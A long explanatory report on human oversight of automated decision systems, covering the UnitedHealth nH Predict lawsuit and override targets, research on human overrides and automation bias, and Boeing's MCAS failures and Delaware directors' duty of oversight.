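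State laws have concentrated on other duties. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed something closer to a certificate. They considered giving the commerce secretary the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026), and President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

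Knight's case offers some support for including the auditors. Knight's staff believed that the firm complied, and if asked for proof, they might well have produced the same incomplete list of controls that they gave their chief executive. An auditor who tried to push the router past $2 million would have found the problem. A certificate could then make the chief executive responsible for fixing it.

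## Staff who overrule an algorithm, in health insurance and in experiments

Nurses and therapists manage rehabilitation stays for UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. They have days to decide whether software is wrong about a patient, while Knight's technicians had minutes to stop a faulty program. The UnitedHealth staff are allowed to approve more care than the software predicts, but patients and their families allege in a lawsuit that the company made them follow it anyway.

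According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the software, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. nH Predict compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The patients in the lawsuit have Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

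### Who decides when a stay ends

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. Each patient has a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, who uses the estimate to plan for discharge, for example by ordering equipment for the home, and to help choose dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. At each review the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only medical directors, who are physicians, may deny coverage, and the company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

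The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and made employees follow its "rigid criteria" under threat of dismissal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a follow-up in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered to reporting by the health news site STAT, recounts that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that those who missed it risked discipline.

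Physicians could have made every denial, as the company maintains, while the target still determined which cases they saw and when.

### How a target can cancel the right to override

One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, a coordinator who approved even one extra day would almost always miss it.

A target for the average stay would leave only a little more room. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total, and the target allows ten extra days across all 50. She may still override the prediction for any one patient. But if three patients each need ten more days than predicted, she is 20 days over the allowance and can meet the target only if other patients leave earlier than predicted.

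Coordinators can't deny care, but they can refer a case sooner or more often. Assume, for illustration, that a physician wrongly ends 10% of stays at each review, and that these mistakes are independent. A patient referred once has a 10% chance of losing coverage wrongly. For a patient referred four times, the chance is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

No physician has to see the prediction for this to happen.

A target like this also distorts the evidence about whether the tool works. If staff end stays near the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate, and a later version trained on those stays will learn from discharges that the earlier version helped to cause. The 2011 bank guidance called for records of overrides partly because they reveal a model's faults, but a 1% target would leave few overrides to record.

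An insurer does have reasons to monitor departures from the algorithm's predictions. Unneeded days cost money, and UnitedHealth points out that Congress intended Medicare Advantage plans to control costs. An insurer could ask a senior nurse to review a sample of files whenever one coordinator's patients stay much longer than predicted. The nurse might find that the coordinator is too generous, or that her patients have stairs at home. If the insurer instead disciplined coordinators for missing a target, it would treat both cases alike.

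### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued the insurer in November 2023.

In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents told customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about their care. The court can compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether any patient qualified for more treatment.

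UnitedHealth then asked for discovery to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split discovery into stages (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2025). The company also resisted disclosing how it measured coordinators' performance, arguing that this was irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care.

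Elkins rejected that argument too. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to produce coordinators' performance and disciplinary records back to November 2017. The company must also produce documents on the goals of nH Predict, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. The records it must produce could show what the target was and how managers enforced it, which matters more here than the code. Elkins left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

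The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. The company introduced both together, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

Another widely repeated figure, the "90% error rate" that social media posts attribute to nH Predict, is even weaker. In the lawsuit, 90% is the share of denials reversed among patients who appealed, and by the lawsuit's estimate only about 0.2% of patients did. Of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals are weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed. They do show that the physicians' review let some bad denials through.

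The plaintiffs want damages for a class of customers, partly on the theory that people overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth did not review claims as it had promised. They opposed the company's late attempt to add a defence based on the prices it had filed with regulators (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Under an earlier timetable, the motion to certify a class was due on 31 December 2026 and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but in the September ruling Elkins invited the parties to propose later dates. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and Georgetown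 Law, which tracks the case, listed filings up to 18 September 2026 and no decision on a class.

### Who must make the decision, by law

Medicare's rules already require a qualified person to make these decisions. In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme, issued a rule for coverage from 2024 that requires insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. In guidance published in February 2024, the agency explained that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient.

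California went further with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that judgement. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients or replace the professional's decision, and regulators may inspect it. The law covers state-regulated health plans and insurers. It probably would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because the federal law that defeated most of his estate's claims also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

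Neither text expressly limits the performance targets an insurer may set for its staff. A company could have a physician sign every denial and still pay coordinators according to how closely they follow the software. Regulators might treat this as supplanting the professional's judgement, but they would have to check bonus plans and disciplinary files to find it.

### What happens when people overrule a score

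These laws are based on the assumption that a person will make a better decision than the software. Researchers have tested that assumption in several workplaces, mostly with statistical tools much simpler than current AI systems.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by their likely performance, but left the final choice to managers. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. The researchers then compared managers who faced similar applicants but differed in how often they hired a yellow candidate while a green one was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. On average, having met the applicants didn't help these managers improve on the test's ratings. Length of employment is only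 one measure of a good hire, but the researchers found no sign that the exceptions produced more productive workers.

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial have shown a more mixed pattern. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail decisions in a large American city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The researchers could not observe whether detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, so they estimated this by comparing stricter and more lenient judges, who received similar cases because the court assigned them almost at random. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make better use of relevant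 information it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

An average across all judges would have hidden the judges who override well. A court would lose their good overrides if it banned overriding, and would get many more bad decisions if it encouraged every judge to override.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a more direct test of whether people notice a tool's mistakes. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, and from 2016 a tool gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when it was high and overriding the recommendation required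 a supervisor's approval. They could also see the caller's account and the family's records. The study measured errors against the corrected score, not against what later happened at home, so it does not establish that the staff's decisions were better for the children.

### Why good reviewers can make results worse

Staff can notice a tool's mistakes, as they did in Allegheny County, and still do harm overall. Suppose reviewers reverse 60% of a tool's wrong decisions and only 10% of its right ones. All the figures below are illustrative and assume 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

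| Tool's accuracy | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net effect of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 40 fewer errors |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 30 more errors |
| 97% | 18 | 97 | 79 more errors |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. Their overrides reduce errors only if the tool is wrong in more than one case in seven. When the tool is more accurate than that, the reviewers reverse more right decisions than wrong ones. An organisation that keeps its override policy while the tool improves may therefore find that overrides have begun to increase errors.

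Counting all errors equally can also mislead. If ending a patient's care too early does five times as much harm as paying for unneeded days, and the reviewers only extend care, the 60 corrections in the middle row outweigh the 90 mistakes by 300 to 90. An insurer could sensibly make it easy to extend a stay beyond the prediction and hard to cut one short. UnitedHealth's rule that coordinators may approve care but not deny it does this, so a target that penalizes longer stays would badly undermine the rule.

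The wider evidence fits the table. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Most of these experiments predate the current generation of AI systems. They also measured short tasks in which nobody could lose a job for disagreeing with the AI.

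### Newer systems and automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should have raised doubts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, even the least experienced group classified about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, that group classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced group about 45%.

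Language models may make the problem worse because the reasons they give for an answer can be persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. All the physicians were free to ignore the advice, but the group given the errors scored about 73%, against 85% for the group given unaltered advice.

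The trial was small and used written cases. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It does show that training and a formal right to disagree were not enough to protect these physicians from bad advice. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians who had seen it succeed hundreds of times might check it less.

A larger study reversed the order of work and had more encouraging results. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians made their own decisions first, and a tool built on GPT-4o checked them in the background, interrupting only for possible serious errors. Clinicians could ignore the warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found about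 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients did not report clearly better recoveries. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

Penda also tracked how often clinicians left serious warnings unresolved, and coached them to respond. So measuring disagreement with an AI system isn't always harmful. Penda's clinicians could clear a warning by reassessing the patient and, where necessary, changing the treatment, whereas a coordinator with a 1% target could meet it only by changing when the patient left.

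### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

The person overruling the tool has to have relevant information that the tool lacks. Hotline staff had heard the caller, and a care coordinator may know that a patient lives alone on the third floor. But hiring managers also had extra information from interviews, and many seem to have given it too much weight. An organisation can't assume that an override is well founded just because the employee met the person concerned.

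Incentives can lead staff to make bad decisions even when they have good information. A manager who is short of staff may hire the candidate who can start on Monday, and a coordinator facing discipline may refer a patient who should stay. Asking employees to "use their judgement" won't offset a target that affects their pay.

The time reviewers spend on a case is easier to measure, and any company can compare it with the time needed to open and read the documents. According to the complaint in a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, described by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If so, a doctor formally made each decision but could not have read the file.

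Feedback is probably the condition that organisations neglect most often. Loan officers, hiring managers and judges never learn how the people they rejected or detained would have behaved. A coordinator may not hear that a patient fell a week after going home. Without this information, people can overrule a tool for years and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Green's case against oversight policies

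Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that governments have relied on human review without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and training or explanations have not reliably solved the problem. He also argues that the policies do harm by letting an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved it.

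Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of human review can point to Allegheny County, where staff noticed bad scores that full automation would have let through. They also argue that reviewers serve purposes besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several, such as giving reasons to the person affected, treating that person with dignity and slowing a process down. A patient who is losing coverage may reasonably want to argue with a physician even if the physician is no more accurate than the software. But Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to decide which purpose the human serves and then provide the conditions for it.

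Green's argument is stronger than his opponents' when an organisation cites human review as its reason for trusting a tool, because the organisation is then making a claim about accuracy that it can test. His opponents are right that a poor record of overrides doesn't justify removing people altogether. The bail study suggests choosing reviewers by their results, and the Nairobi study suggests changing when they see the machine's answer. Neither remedy was available to Green when he wrote, and neither has yet been tried on a health insurer's decisions.

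The Lokken case complicates his prediction about blame. The plaintiffs sued the company, not the coordinators or the physicians. But UnitedHealth's defence depends on the physicians having made every denial themselves. If that defence succeeds, patients who want to know why their care ended will have to seek an explanation from the medical directors.

### What an override rule should state

An insurer that wants its coordinators to use a tool like nH Predict without being bound by its predictions should first list the permitted grounds for overriding it. A coordinator may extend a stay because of a fact that the tool did not have or had wrong, such as a new infection or a carer who has fallen ill. The insurer should also allow "other", with a sentence of explanation, because a closed list would exclude the unusual cases that it employs people to handle. The rule should require coordinators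 to set the prediction aside if the tool has used another patient's record or a diagnosis that has since changed.

Coordinators should write down their own estimate before they see the tool's. The record would then hold both figures, the final decision, the reason and the time spent on the file. This takes a minute or two per review, and without it the insurer cannot tell whether a coordinator agreed with the tool or just copied it.

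Later, someone outside the coordinators' department should compare these decisions with what happened to patients, including falls, returns to hospital and successful appeals. The comparison has to include the predictions coordinators accepted as well as those they overrode, because automation bias shows up only in the accepted ones. Coordinators with harder patients will have worse outcomes, so the insurer should assign some cases at random. It could then compare coordinators much as the bail researchers compared judges. It should also plant errors in a few training files each quarter and count how many staff catch. The retailer with the refund agent needs the same test to know whether its reviewers still catch 75% of errors.

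Staff need protection if they are to use the rule. The insurer should not set individuals, teams or their managers a target for agreeing with the tool, and should not discipline anyone for an honest override with recorded reasons. But if a coordinator's overrides turn out badly for patients over a reasonable number of cases, the insurer can retrain her or require a colleague's agreement, since it would be responding to outcomes and not to how often she disagreed.

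The accountable executive should approve this rule, along with every bonus scheme or performance target that mentions the tool's output. Otherwise, a human resources department could set a 1% target as a routine efficiency measure without realising it had changed the override threshold for every patient. The board doesn't need to approve individual grounds for an override. But if the company has promised customers that physicians and clinical staff decide their care, directors should see the override rate, the results of the planted errors and any staff targets linked to the tool, because those figures are the best evidence of whether the company is keeping that promise.

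## The Boeing 737 MAX and a board's legal duty to monitor

Directors who never ask how a critical system is performing can, in rare cases, be held personally liable. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's central risks. One of the most prominent tests of that duty involved Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people.

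In both crashes, an automated function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when it shouldn't have. MCAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Boeing designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low-speed flight and made it more powerful without adequately reassessing what could go wrong.

### How MCAS gained power and lost a safeguard

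The MAX was the fourth generation of a jet that regulators first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, so they tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If this angle, called the *angle of attack*, gets too high, the wings stall, meaning they lose lift. MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

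In June 2019 the Seattle Times reported that the original version of MCAS acted only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a strong g-force of the kind a sharp turn produces. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

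The tail has less effect when an aircraft flies slowly, so Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing also stopped using the g-force signal, because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without producing one. MCAS then relied on the angle of attack, which it read from a single sensor even though every MAX carried two. A fact sheet from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) states that relying on one sensor went against long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

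### What Boeing knew and what it told pilots

Boeing relied on pilots to override MCAS if it activated by mistake, and a typical pilot took about four seconds to react. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that Boeing repeatedly cited this test in an internal document between 2015 and 2018 but never told the FAA or the airlines, because no rule specifically required it to.

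The redesigned MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have about 1.1 degrees of unwanted movement to correct, while one who took ten seconds would have the full 2.5 degrees.

Several Boeing employees asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger it. The following June another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not do so in either crash. Later that month an engineer asked whether repeated activations during a test were a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. The committee concluded that this happened on both aircraft.

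Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than 16 hours of training, and no time in a simulator, to switch to the MAX. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf accepted the plan.

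About three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, the programme's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company had left MCAS out because pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft, not the details of its systems.

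Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. But the report quotes Boeing's own emails and records at length. It also says that it is hard to know whether Boeing meant to deceive pilots or used poor judgement.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times as the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 on board. Boeing first told airlines about MCAS by name in the weeks after the crash. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 on board. Three days later, the FAA became the last aviation authority to ground the MAX.

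The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total, and MCAS could start again seconds after a pilot corrected it. The refund agent's $600 limit has the same weakness if the agent can pay several refunds on one order.

### Business judgement and the duty of oversight

Delaware courts rarely second-guess a board decision that turned out badly. Under the *business judgment rule*, they uphold it if the directors acted in good faith, had no conflict of interest and took reasonable care to inform themselves. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) explains that directors may rely on experience and intuition. They may also delegate decisions to executives, but they must still organise and supervise what they delegate.

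The *duty of oversight* covers that supervision. It comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors, and lawyers still call these lawsuits Caremark claims. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that failed to report suspicious transactions, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty in two ways:

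1. They make no good-faith effort to set up a system of reporting or controls.
2. They have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring serious warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Either way, directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most Delaware companies shield their directors from damages for careless decisions, as state law allows.

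*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the first kind of claim. Ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the company's board had no food-safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety. Managers followed food regulations and dealt with inspectors, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not amount to a reporting system for the board. The court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream.

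In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of these cases, ruled that officers owe the duty too. It allowed a claim against the former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom stockholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment there. An officer's duty generally covers only the area he or she runs, and includes reporting serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem. In a 2026 case about the property broker eXp, the court again let such a claim proceed against senior officers as well as directors, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). An executive who is responsible for an AI system and hides evidence of its failures could therefore be liable even if the directors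 are not.

### Why most claims fail

The stockholders sue on behalf of the company, so any damages go to the company. They usually have to show at the start, with specific facts, that most of its directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue, for example because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The facts often come from board minutes obtained under Delaware's inspection law. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recalls that William Allen, the judge in the original case, called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

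Bankruptcy can make an oversight claim easier to bring. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed most of the claims against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, who were accused of failing to oversee its compliance with federal drug rules. An administrator appointed after the bankruptcy was suing directly for the company, so he did not face the usual hurdle for stockholders, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. If an AI system bankrupted a company, its directors might face the same kind of lawsuit.

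### What Boeing's board did not monitor

In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let stockholders proceed with an oversight claim against Boeing's directors over the two MAX crashes. At that stage, she had to accept the stockholders' well-supported allegations as true. They alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that the board did not require management to report on safety, so directors heard about it only when executives chose to raise it, and that safety warnings from employees stayed inside the company.

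Boeing's dealings with the FAA did not substitute for safety monitoring by the board, just as Blue Bell's dealings with food inspectors had not. According to the ruling, the board held its first call about the Lion Air crash on 23 November, more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. Zurn found it reasonable to infer that directors had treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem and had not questioned whether the aircraft was safe.

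The directors settled two months after the ruling, without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. *Duty of Oversight* describes the settlement as one of the largest ever in a lawsuit of this kind. The settlement ended the case before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

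A safety committee might not have prevented the crashes, because it would have depended on reports from executives who, according to the congressional committee, did not fully understand MCAS themselves. But with a standing request for every test result that Boeing's engineers rated "catastrophic", directors would have seen the 2012 simulator test result six years before the first crash. Even without understanding the aerodynamics, they could have asked what had changed since the test.

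### The same judge, five years later

After the crashes, the board created a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise. Boeing also set up a safety organisation that reported to this committee, and management presented safety risks at every board meeting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*.

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers had removed the bolts to repair earlier defects and had not put them back or recorded removing them, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). Stockholders sued again, alleging that the board had ignored reports about supplier problems, inexperienced workers and weak quality control.

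Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court sitting as a trial judge, dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. She noted that the complaint contained 95 pages reciting routine reports and presentations to the board. The stockholders also argued that the directors acted in bad faith by keeping production targets despite general safety risks. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that she rejected this argument because the stockholders had not alleged that the targets broke the law, and knowing about general risks did not prove bad faith.

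Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that the court took a narrower approach than in other recent cases. Boeing's lawyers, writing on the same forum, emphasise that directors are not liable if they reasonably believe they are fulfilling their duty. The facts also differed from those of the earlier case, in which the board was accused of having no system for monitoring safety and settled for $237.5 million. In the later case the board had such a system, and it won even though part of an aircraft had come off in flight.

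A board can therefore do much to protect itself by setting up a committee and receiving regular reports, whether or not these make the product safer. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, warn that documents and audits could similarly replace real judgement under European rules on AI. They think courts should defer to directors only if the directors engage with the AI systems they rely on, which is more than Delaware's bad-faith test requires.

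### A poor decision about AI or no oversight of it

Zillow's house-buying losses came mainly from a business risk. Zillow is a Washington company, but under Delaware's rules a board that had studied the forecasts and accepted that risk would probably not have been liable. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because the duty of oversight does not make directors liable for failing to predict business losses.

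Safety and legal compliance are different. Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to help decide when to end patients' coverage, the law requires a physician to review each refusal, and the directors have no conflicts of interest.

| What the board did (hypothetical insurer) | How a Delaware court would probably see it |
|---|---|
| Studied the forecast savings and legal controls, approved the system and lost $50 million when it failed to save money | A business judgement, with no liability |
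| Knew that physicians had to review refusals but never set up any way to learn whether they did | Possible breach of the first kind |
| Received repeated reports that physicians were not reading the files and knowingly left the problem alone | Possible breach of the second kind |
| Received the same reports and ordered a fix that turned out to be inadequate | Probably no liability, because it tried |

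In the second and third rows, the stockholders would still need evidence of bad faith. In the second, their case would be stronger if the system ended thousands of patients' coverage than if it handled a few unusual claims. A court is more likely to treat AI as a central risk when the AI controls the safety of a company's main product or a heavily regulated part of its business. That would cover driverless taxis and probably the models that AI laboratories sell, but not a chatbot that books meeting rooms.

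These predictions remain untested. No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Even ordinary oversight claims seldom reach trial. An $8 billion case about users' privacy against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first oversight trial involving a public company's director, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A trial of Blue Bell's directors finished in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that they would very probably win, although their testimony about how the company reported and monitored red flags had raised the court's eyebrows.

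Companies can set up basic reports without a court ruling. A July 2026 guide on Mondaq recommends a regular list of the company's important AI uses, sorted by risk and by how critical the decisions are, with one named executive responsible for checking it. Directors of the insurer in the table would at least have learned from such a list that AI was influencing when coverage ended, but they would still have had to ask whether physicians were reading the files.

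### Should directors set the limits themselves?

One argument for having directors set the limits on an AI system is that managers gain from loosening them. The Boeing case supports this argument. Leverkuhn and Teal approved the MCAS redesign while responsible for a programme that aimed to avoid simulator training, which a full safety review could have put at risk. Zillow's executives faced a similar temptation because higher offers brought them closer to their purchase target. Directors usually own shares and also want the company to grow, but a delayed launch hurts them less than it hurts the manager who promised it.

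The opposing view is that directors work part-time and lack the technical knowledge to choose good limits. Few of Boeing's directors could have known whether 2.5 degrees was too much. Directors who choose a number they don't understand may get it wrong, and engineers can then say that the board approved it. On this view, directors should hire competent executives, check how they make decisions and step in when the process fails. Delaware law is closer to this view, since it requires boards to make a good-faith effort to monitor but does not tell them what limits to set.

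Checking the process is harder with AI. Langenbucher notes that directors can question a human expert, and German courts expect them to test whether the expert's advice is plausible. They cannot question a system in this way if nobody can inspect its reasoning. Mondaq suggests that directors rely on the people who checked the output rather than on the output itself, because Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts assumes that the expert is a person. Law firm Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026) adds that directors in Europe may eventually breach their duties by refusing to use AI if it has become standard in their industry.

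Both sides are partly right because they have different limits in mind. Directors could have ruled that no single sensor failure may make a MAX uncontrollable. Setting that rule requires no knowledge of stabiliser angles. Engineers would then have had to choose the angle and prove that the design met the rule. For an AI system, the board can set the greatest harm it will accept and leave the referral threshold to people who can calculate it, as the retailer does with its refund agent.

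### When the approval describes an older system

Checking management's process also fails if the records no longer match the system. Erpenbach argued in *Board Oversight of AI* (July 2026) that an AI tool can keep its approval, documents and place on the risk register while its role changes. Staff may begin to follow a tool that was meant only to advise them, or use a document summariser to rank job applicants. A supplier's update can also change how a tool behaves without triggering a new review.

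MCAS, which she does not discuss, is a good example of her point. Boeing kept the system's name but changed the speeds at which it worked, its power and the signals it needed. The FAA official who let Boeing remove it from the manual had the older version in mind.

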